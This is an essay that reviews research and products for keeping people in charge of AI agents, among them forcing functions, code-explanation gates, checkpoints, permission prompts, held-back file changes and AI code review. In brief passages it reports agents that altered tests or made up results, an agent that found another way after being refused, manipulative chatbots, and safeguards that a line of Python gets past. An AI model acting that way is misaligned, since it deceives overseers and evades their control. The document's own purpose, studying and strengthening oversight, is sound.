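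People rated the forcing functions as more complex. They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. In the individual ratings, the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effort, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. They warn that forcing functions may therefore widen the gap between the two groups. But the groups gained almost equally in identifying the main source of carbohydrate, by 21 and 17 points, so the evidence for a widening gap is mixed. People who enjoy effort liked the forcing functions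 less than plain advice. The others rated both about the same, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that they might accept stricter designs.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Choosing an ingredient is a single decision, but an agent may produce a six-step plan and then pages of work based on it. In an experiment in July and August 2025, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people find mistakes in both the plan and the work.

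In one study, 214 people in Britain and the United States worked on five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a tidied set of council minutes and a news summary. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft that a model had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated: a wrong step in the plan for the product reviews, a missing necessary step in the plan for the minutes, and irrelevant steps in the plan for the news summary.

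Participants first rated how ready the work was. What they did next depended on their group.

- The "Assumptions" group (45 people) picked at least one step of the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed, either from a list of suggestions or in their own words.
- The "What if" group (50 people) picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group (59 people) answered both sets of questions.
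- The remaining 60 people just pressed "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance if someone missed a planted error and accepted the work in their feedback. They also measured how often people changed their ratings, how demanding they found the task and how helpful they found the questions.

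The Assumptions group relied too much on the AI least often and the What if group most often, a statistically significant but fairly small difference. The Assumptions group didn't do significantly better than the people who just pressed "Proceed" and saw no questions. The What if group did slightly worse than they did, which may also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between these two kinds of question than of a benefit from asking either one.

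The Assumptions group also changed their ratings more often than the "What if" and no-question groups. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between people, and a changed rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

The Assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy of any group, but after a similar adjustment, its odds of giving correct feedback were less than half those of the group with no questions. The same analysis also made the tasks with planted errors look easier than the ones without, which is the opposite of the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, but Ghosh and colleagues present it as a result about accuracy. The benefit of the Assumptions questions is uncertain until somebody explains the conflict.

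Separate interviews with 12 people show how such questions can help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The Assumptions question prompted them to return to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that wasn't in the source. Others had ignored the plan or barely looked at the source until a question prompted them to go back. Imagining what would happen if a step failed took more effort, and one person complained that it "interrupted my thought process".

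### What users like and what helps them

Ghosh and colleagues report that users rated the What if questions more helpful than the Assumptions questions, even though the Assumptions group did better. The difference in ratings wasn't significant, however, and six of the 12 interviewees preferred Assumptions, compared with four who preferred What if. The mismatch between perceived helpfulness and performance is clearer in the group that answered both sets, which rated the questions significantly more helpful than either of the other groups did but didn't have significantly lower overreliance than any other group.

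A company that chose between these designs by asking users would therefore pick the one with the most questions. Users would spend more time on it and probably feel they had been thorough, but they might not catch more errors.

Ratings can also lead a company to drop a design that works. Welzel and Vincent describe research by Chen and colleagues in which people preferred automated help because it took less effort, though it helped their thinking less. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar finding that students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but did better on tests after demanding ones. Users notice the effort of checking but not the errors they miss, so a company that wants to know which design works has to count how often people catch known errors, as these researchers did.

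### Explaining code before using it

Programmers have a special reason to skip thinking, because code can work without anyone understanding it. One participant in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of people using GitHub Copilot on an existing project, passed all 13 tests but then scored 5 out of 13 on questions about the code. In interviews for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), all 33 participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. But about half reported no difference when they rated their understanding of code they had just produced.

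Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested a strict remedy called an Explanation Gate. The 78 participants, students and recent graduates of coding courses, had up to 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing courses. One group wrote the code by hand. Another used Cursor with a Claude model and could apply its code with a click. A third group used the same tools but had to explain how each block of code worked before applying it. A second model graded each explanation from 1 to 5, and the code stayed locked until the participant scored at least 3. To pass, participants had to explain why the code worked, not just restate what it did.

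The researcher then switched off the AI and put a bug into each person's program. The page showed that a student had joined a course, but the course vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | By hand | AI without the gate | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average score of the finished page | 65% | 92% | 89% |
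| Fixed the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

With the gate, people were more than twice as likely to fix the bug, and they still built the page faster than those who worked by hand. This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, but the gate's question may have worked partly as a hint. It was about how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to what the page remembers, and the bug was a fault in those updates. A bug in another part of the program would have been a fairer test. The participants were also beginners, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that experts might gain nothing from the gate.

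The gate helped people understand the assistant's code, but the finished pages scored about the same with it as without it. That understanding matters most when somebody has to repair the code without AI or judge whether the AI's own repair is right. It is less useful to a programmer who can ask a good agent to fix the bug.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller effect in another series of experiments. Students had to work with generated code in one of seven ways before they could use it. Some retyped it, some put scrambled lines in order and some looked for errors that the AI had added on purpose. In the most promising version, the AI revealed each line only after the student answered a question about what the next step should do.

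In the first study, 82 students later wrote similar programs without AI. Those who had worked step by step averaged 58%, compared with 32% for those who had received the code and an explanation. Each group had only ten or eleven students, so even this gap could be due to chance. In the second study, 42 students each tried improved versions of the two best techniques, as well as plain code. They averaged 55% after working step by step, 64% after predicting the values of variables and 58% after plain code, but the differences were not significant.

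The effect on time was much clearer. The step-by-step version took 1.8 times as long as plain code, and predicting values took 2.7 times as long. The step-by-step version made students' confidence match their ability slightly better, but the match was still weak.

The two sets of results may not conflict. Sankaranarayanan tested people on the program they had just explained, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether students could write or complete similar ones. Explaining a piece of code may help someone understand that code, which is what matters for checking an assistant's work, without making them a better programmer.

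Some products have optional versions of these ideas. Claude Code has a Learning style that leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write, and ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that nobody has evaluated whether either closes the gap in understanding. People also set rules for themselves. A student in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) rewrote AI code and made sure they understood it before using it.

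### A quiz before the merge

A team can also test understanding later, just before a pull request is merged into the shared project. *pr quiz*, a free add-on for GitHub, has a model write a quiz about the pull request, which its author must pass before merging. By default, the author gets three attempts. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool that sends the diff to Claude and gets back multiple-choice questions. It argues that automatic tools catch bad style and tests catch broken features, but nothing detects when a programmer doesn't understand the change.

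A good quiz is hard to write. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested programmers with four questions on each piece of code, covering how to maintain it, what it does overall, what it would do with a given input and how its parts fit together. The code stayed on the screen, but people had only two to three minutes to answer, so they couldn't easily put off reading it until the quiz. A team's quiz would need a similar limit, or people could look up each answer in the diff. *pr quiz* lets a team allow unlimited attempts, which lets anyone eventually pass by guessing.

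Even a good quiz tests whether the author knows what the code does, not whether the code is right. Suppose the discount function wrongly excludes orders of exactly $100, and the quiz includes a question about what such an order would cost. An author who reads the code carefully will choose $100 and pass, because that answer matches the code. The quiz helps only if the author also remembers that the customer should pay $90.

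### Empty answers, wasted time and faster rivals

Users can try to defeat a forcing function by typing something meaningless, and Sankaranarayanan's participants often tried something close to that. Of the explanations that the gate rejected, 62% just repeated the prompt or the names in the code. A text box that accepts anything would have let the first attempt through, but this gate graded the answers, and participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

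A programmer at work could get past the grading by asking another chatbot to write the explanation. Users can also try to skip the question, so Sankaranarayanan's software had to undo direct edits to the file and intercept Cursor's "Keep File" button, which would otherwise have let the code in.

The Assumptions questions had no right answers, so people could have clicked anything. Most seem to have taken them seriously, because on average they examined more than one step when only one was compulsory. But this was a single paid hour. Someone who sees the same question every day for a year may stop reading it, as people do with permission prompts.

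Friction also slows safe work as much as risky work. Sankaranarayanan's gate took roughly two minutes for each block of code. Suppose that a block has a 5% chance of containing an error and that explaining it raises the chance of catching the error by 20 percentage points. Explaining the block then saves time on average only if the error would take more than 2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 200 minutes to deal with. A wrong price in the shop could easily take that long, but a button in the wrong shade of blue would not. If the owner's agent writes 50 blocks in a day and only five affect prices or customers' data, explaining just those five takes 10 minutes instead of 100.

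Customers might also leave for a faster product. None of these experiments gave people that choice, but the signs aren't encouraging. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, 72% of the people who used the Explanation Gate at first called it annoying or an obstacle, and 15 of the 42 students in the second study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues were reluctant to use the technique that took longest. Many of the Explanation Gate users who later fixed the bug credited the gate with showing them where to look, but a customer who cancels in the first week would leave before seeing that benefit.

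This objection is strongest for friction inside an editor, because a programmer can easily switch to another editor. It is weaker for a quiz on the shared project, because the quiz applies to everyone's changes, whichever assistant they used. The team that requires the quiz also has to deal with the errors, so it has more reason to keep the quiz than a company selling editors does.

### Keeping friction for a few decisions

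Buçinca and colleagues suggested using the most effective forcing functions only in the small share of cases where thinking harder was likely to improve the decision. Their results fit this suggestion. People forced to think about every answer may have rejected some good advice along with the bad, although that loss was small enough to be due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly recommends putting human review where it can change the outcome.

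The best experimental support comes from *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used dark patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected a dark pattern. People followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations when they got no warning and 54% when they got one at the right moment. Explaining the dark patterns in advance made no significant difference.

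This supports interrupting people at particular moments, but not making them do more work. When the warning also required a written response, people followed 63% of the recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from the rate with the plain warning or no warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements about violence.

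Asking less often may not make people more careful, either. In Yan's experiment on permissions, people who had to judge ten of an assistant's actions blocked no more of the excessive ones than people who had to judge all 18. The main argument for selective friction is therefore that it saves time. None of these experiments compared asking about every change with asking the same questions about only the risky ones. To use selective friction, a company would first need a reliable way to tell which changes are risky.

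According to *Vibe Coding*, Amazon ran a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to about 335 critical systems required review by two people, formal documentation and approval. Amazon accepted the delay, which suggests that a large company can tolerate such friction despite commercial pressure when failures are expensive enough. The reset is weaker evidence that the extra reviewers caught errors.

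## Designs that make checking cheaper or better aimed

Forcing people to think can raise *d*, the chance that a review catches an error, but it also raises *c*, the time the review takes. A design can instead lower *c*. The review in the earlier example was worth doing at 4 minutes but not at 9, so an editor that makes checking quicker can give people a reason to check without asking them to be more diligent. A design can also point people to the parts of the work where *p* × *L* is highest, so they get most of the benefit from a fraction of the reading.

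### Smaller changes and highlighted lines

The obvious remedy for a 1,181-line diff is to split it up. GitHub offers stacked pull requests, which divide a large change into an ordered series of small ones. For the shop's discount, the first might contain the price calculation, the second the basket and checkout pages, and the third the confirmation email. The owner could then read the first closely and skim the third. Reading everything would take as long as before, so the owner saves time only by knowing what to skim. Splitting can also hide an error such as the double discount, because each pull request looks right on its own. Somebody still has to place a test order with the changes combined.

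Highlighting is also meant to direct checking within a change, by colouring the parts that most need it. Choosing those parts is hard. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, a 2023 study, tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. One marked the tokens the model had been least likely to generate, as some commercial products do, and it helped no more than plain code. The other marked the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit. It led to faster work and better-aimed edits, and the participants preferred it.

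The difference makes sense, because a variable name can be improbable when a dozen others would work as well, while a "greater than" sign in the discount rule can be very probable and still wrong. But highlights based on what programmers usually change would tend to miss the errors that programmers usually overlook. The study also tested short completions, whereas an agent's work may contain hundreds of lines that warrant highlighting.

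A team could instead mark lines by how much damage an error would do, such as by flagging all code that handles prices or customer data. The team wouldn't have to guess whether a line is wrong, and the marks would help the many reviewers who, according to LeadDev's survey, don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. But someone would have to keep a list of high-risk files up to date.

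### Plans and checkpoints

A plan is easier to check than code because it is short and in ordinary language. The user sees the steps before the agent starts, and can correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, so people do use this opportunity. But if a plan correctly says "orders of $100 or more" and the agent later types the wrong comparison sign in the code, the user can't find that error by reading the plan.

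Checkpoints catch some of these later errors by pausing the agent partway through. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven of them disliked having to check only at the end. When people found a bad result, they typically went back through the steps to the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers then built a model that estimates how long each part of this routine takes and how likely each step is to be right, and places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time.

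In their shopping task, the agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has an 87.5% chance of being right. Suppose the user can check its work partway through only once, after step four. If the agent has already made a mistake by then, stopping it avoids having to repeat the last four steps, which saves 80 seconds. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%, so the checkpoint saves an average of 33 seconds. If checking takes 10 seconds, the checkpoint is worth having. With an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the same checkpoint saves an average of only about 3 seconds, so the user would do better to wait until the end.

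Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time because people had only the latest steps to consider. This gives some support for smaller changes too.

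The experiment favoured checkpoints because six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and a good agent in 2026 makes far fewer. The participants also sat and watched, whereas a programmer who leaves an agent running for an afternoon may come back to find it waiting at a checkpoint it reached after five minutes. And the model accounts only for time, so a very reliable agent could delete a database without stopping at a checkpoint first. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions should always stop before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

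### Prompts that describe the effect

A permission prompt usually shows a command. In one set of tests, Codex wrapped simple file operations in commands of up to 330 characters. A better prompt would describe the result, for example "Delete 4,210 orders from the live database. There is no backup." Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone. They also recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. That choice would have helped the interviewee who refused several of Codex's requests and then watched it carry on another way.

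Developers seem to want such designs. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible, not just for more reliable agents.

Better prompts still interrupt people, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* criticised companies for offering only automated judgement as an alternative. The paper compares 21 proposed permission systems with five products from Anthropic and OpenAI that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026. The proposals have three main goals: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model's judgement. None achieves all three. The products did worse on these goals but were better at letting users change their minds later.

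Some of the controls were also misleading. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when its setting for doing so was "Needs approval". Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. A draft does little harm, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that nothing happens without their approval. Codex, by contrast, had a separate switch for its automatic reviewer, which was off by default.

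### Rules written in advance

People who dislike both constant prompts and an automatic judge could write their own rules. Yan tested this in the experiment with a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group judged all 18 actions, and another judged the ten that a model passed on to them. A third group of 35 people began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

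| | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | Users set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They blocked significantly fewer than the people who judged everything, but the difference from the model-screened group was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

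The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put the decision off until the action came up, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The clearest case is reading private information. No task required it, so "never" would have blocked every such action without interfering with any task, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

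It is harder to explain why these people approved more when asked. Those who chose "never" didn't see a prompt, so the people who did see one may have been more permissive to begin with, but that can't explain the whole difference. Thirty-one of the 35 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of them approved $12 of unrequested travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, the group's approval rate would be 54%, compared with 35% among those who judged every action. Perhaps people who had just set a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

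The rules were also very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted, so "ask" was a sensible choice for someone who couldn't foresee what the day would involve. Yan suggests narrower rules, which the software could propose after several similar approvals and the user could then confirm. The confirmation is essential because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may only mean that someone is tired.

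Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so a company that relied on their ratings could not have known that one design protected them less.

### Changes that wait until the user accepts them

Much of the difficulty with prompts disappears if the user can undo whatever the agent does, but often they can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, drawn from bug trackers, forums, social media and security databases. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those 207, the harm reached files outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

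Failures of the products' own safeguards contributed to 147 of the 290 cases, more than failures of user review did. Many of these safeguards scan commands for dangerous words, so a product that blocks the usual deletion command may still let the agent delete the same file with a line of Python. The cases come from reports that people chose to make public, so they show how things go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

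The study proposes a remedy called YoloFS. It is a file system, the part of a computer that stores and retrieves files.

- It holds back changes. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the user's real files stay as they were until the user reviews the changes and accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then go back to an earlier snapshot.
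- It stops certain files from being opened without permission, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer can become a rule that applies whichever command the agent tries next.

This design fixes two of the faults described earlier. Its list of changes includes those made by scripts, which Visual Studio Code's list leaves out. If the user ignores the changes, the old files stay in place, whereas many editors leave the new code in the project.

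The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code and an early-2026 model on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten. With YoloFS, the model detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task. One installation script overwrote the project's settings, and the model classed the new settings as "safe and expected". YoloFS still held those changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

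It is unknown whether a real user would have done so, because a program stood in for the user. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines long, so a deleted file was easy to notice. In a large project, one command may change thousands of files, and users may skip the list of changes just as they skip long diffs.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and about 99% of the tasks succeeded either way. Codex also needed 0.4 responses and completed every task, so holding back changes, as YoloFS does, isn't the only way to reduce prompts.

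YoloFS can't hold back changes made on another company's servers. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, the request went straight to Railway. YoloFS might have stopped the agent from reading the access token, depending on where the file was, but only Railway could have delayed the deletion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a more general approach, in which agents take tentative actions and the system reverses them if the user later rejects them. That would work for a calendar entry, but an email would have to wait in an outbox, because nobody can recall it once a customer has read it.

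### Tests and a second AI reviewer

An automated test runs the code and compares the result with the correct one. It takes seconds and works as well on the hundredth change as on the first. A test that places an order of exactly $100 and checks that the total is $90 would catch the misplaced "greater than" sign every time.

The test is useful only if its expected answer is right. If the agent misunderstood the rule as "more than $100", it may write that rule into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. Wu and colleagues cite interviews in which developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct. Some agents in the 290 reports changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the code, or made up test results. So the expected totals should come from the shop owner, and any change to a test should appear at the top of the diff.

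A second model can read the parts that no test covers. GitHub's Copilot code review comments on a pull request and suggests fixes, and GitHub estimates that a review costs between 5 cents and $5 in credits, depending on its size and depth. Suppose a $1 review catches 60% of errors, and the change has a 5% chance of containing an error that would cost $2,000. Spending $1 on the review would then prevent an average of $60 of damage.

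Whether a person should still read the change depends on which errors are left. After a clean AI review, the chance of an error is about 2%. If a person would catch 80% of the remaining errors, reading is still worth about $32. If the remaining errors are subtle and a person would catch only 20% of them, reading is worth only about $8, which is less than ten minutes of a programmer's time costs.

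The second model may also miss the same errors as the first. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* explains that a model reviewing its own work is limited by the same training data that led to the mistake, so GitHub's experimental Rubber Duck feature uses a reviewer from a different family of models. According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, combining two models raised the share of critical bugs caught in a benchmark from 61.3% to 66.2%, at $3 per pull request. If two reviewers each caught 61.3% and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 85%. The much smaller gain suggests that models miss many of the same bugs, although the second model may have been weaker, and the system discards some findings when combining them.

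GitHub writes in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that it shifted its AI code reviewer's focus from thoroughness toward comments that help developers "move a pull request forward quickly". It tests the reviewer on code with known problems and also tracks developers' reactions. The tests can reveal bugs the reviewer missed, but developers can't react to a missed bug that nobody has noticed.

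### When Copilot's approval counts

Many teams require at least one approval before merging a pull request. GitHub used to state in its instructions that Copilot left only comments, which didn't count toward this requirement. In an earlier article, GitHub described the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it".

That changed on 1 September 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every Copilot review would include a judgement on whether the pull request was ready. By default, this judgement does not count towards the approval requirement, but an administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that counts just as a colleague's would. Administrators can limit this to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval. The feature is still in public preview.

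This setting is a fair convenience by the earlier definition, because an administrator has to choose it and can easily reverse it. For the text of a help page, it saves a colleague's time at little risk. But a team could gradually remove every human reader without deciding to. Since August, GitHub (2026) has also let Copilot automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If a project requires one approval and Copilot can give it, the person who merges the change may be the only human involved.

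Three details make this riskier. Copilot doesn't review the files that list a project's outside software packages, where a malicious package would appear. It takes its reviewing instructions from the proposed version of the project, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. GitHub explains that this lets teams test new instructions before merging them. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot now closes its own comments when it finds that a later commit has dealt with them, so if it is wrong, an unfixed problem drops off the list of open comments. GitHub still advises adding a human review.

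When Copilot's agent opens a pull request, the automated workflows that run the tests by default wait for a person to approve them, because they may have access to passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators drop this step. Dropping it gets reviewers their test results sooner, and is sensible if the workflows can't reach anything secret.

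### One session, redesigned

Suppose the shop owner, who can read code, asks an agent to add the 10% discount on orders of $100 or more. The agent takes 60 actions in ten minutes and writes 155 lines of code. If the owner spent ten seconds on an approval prompt for each action and read all the code at ten lines a minute, supervising the agent carefully would take about 25 minutes. Most people would press Enter 60 times and skim the code. In the following invented design, the owner makes four decisions.

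| When | What the owner sees | Why the owner decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | A short plan, and a request for the correct totals of four sample orders | Only the owner knows what the rule should be | 2 minutes |
| During the work | A test script is trying to read the live payment key | Nobody can undo the reading of a secret | 15 seconds |
| After the work | The 35 lines that affect prices or the database, and the results of the sample orders | An error here would cost the most | 5 minutes |
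| Before launch | A request to add a column to the live database, with the age of the backup and the time needed to restore it | It affects customers' data and is hard to reverse | 1 minute |

One sample order is for exactly $100 and goes through both the basket and the checkout. The owner enters the expected total, $90, before the agent writes anything, so the agent can't build its own misunderstanding into the test. If the code applies the discount twice, the total comes to $81 and the test fails.

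The other 58 actions need no prompt because they happen in a copy of the project with a test database, and the owner can throw away the whole copy. The request for the payment key does prompt the owner, with one button that refuses the request and another that forbids the agent to look for a different way to get the key. The owner presses the second because a test doesn't need the live key.

The job has no checkpoint in the middle because the agent could redo it in ten minutes. If it took three hours, a pause to check the work after the price calculation would be worth the interruption.

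At the end, the list of changes comes from the file system, so it includes anything a script altered. A model from a different family reviews all 155 lines. On its own, it can approve the pull request containing the confirmation email, but not the one containing the prices. The owner reads the price calculation and the database change, then accepts the work. The agent asks to change the live database only after the owner has accepted.

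This takes a little over eight minutes, and the owner never reads the other 120 lines. If the confirmation email shows the old price, and the tests and the second model both miss it, a few customers will write in and the owner can fix it that day. A miscalculated price might go unnoticed until the shop does its accounts, so the owner reads the lines that calculate the price.
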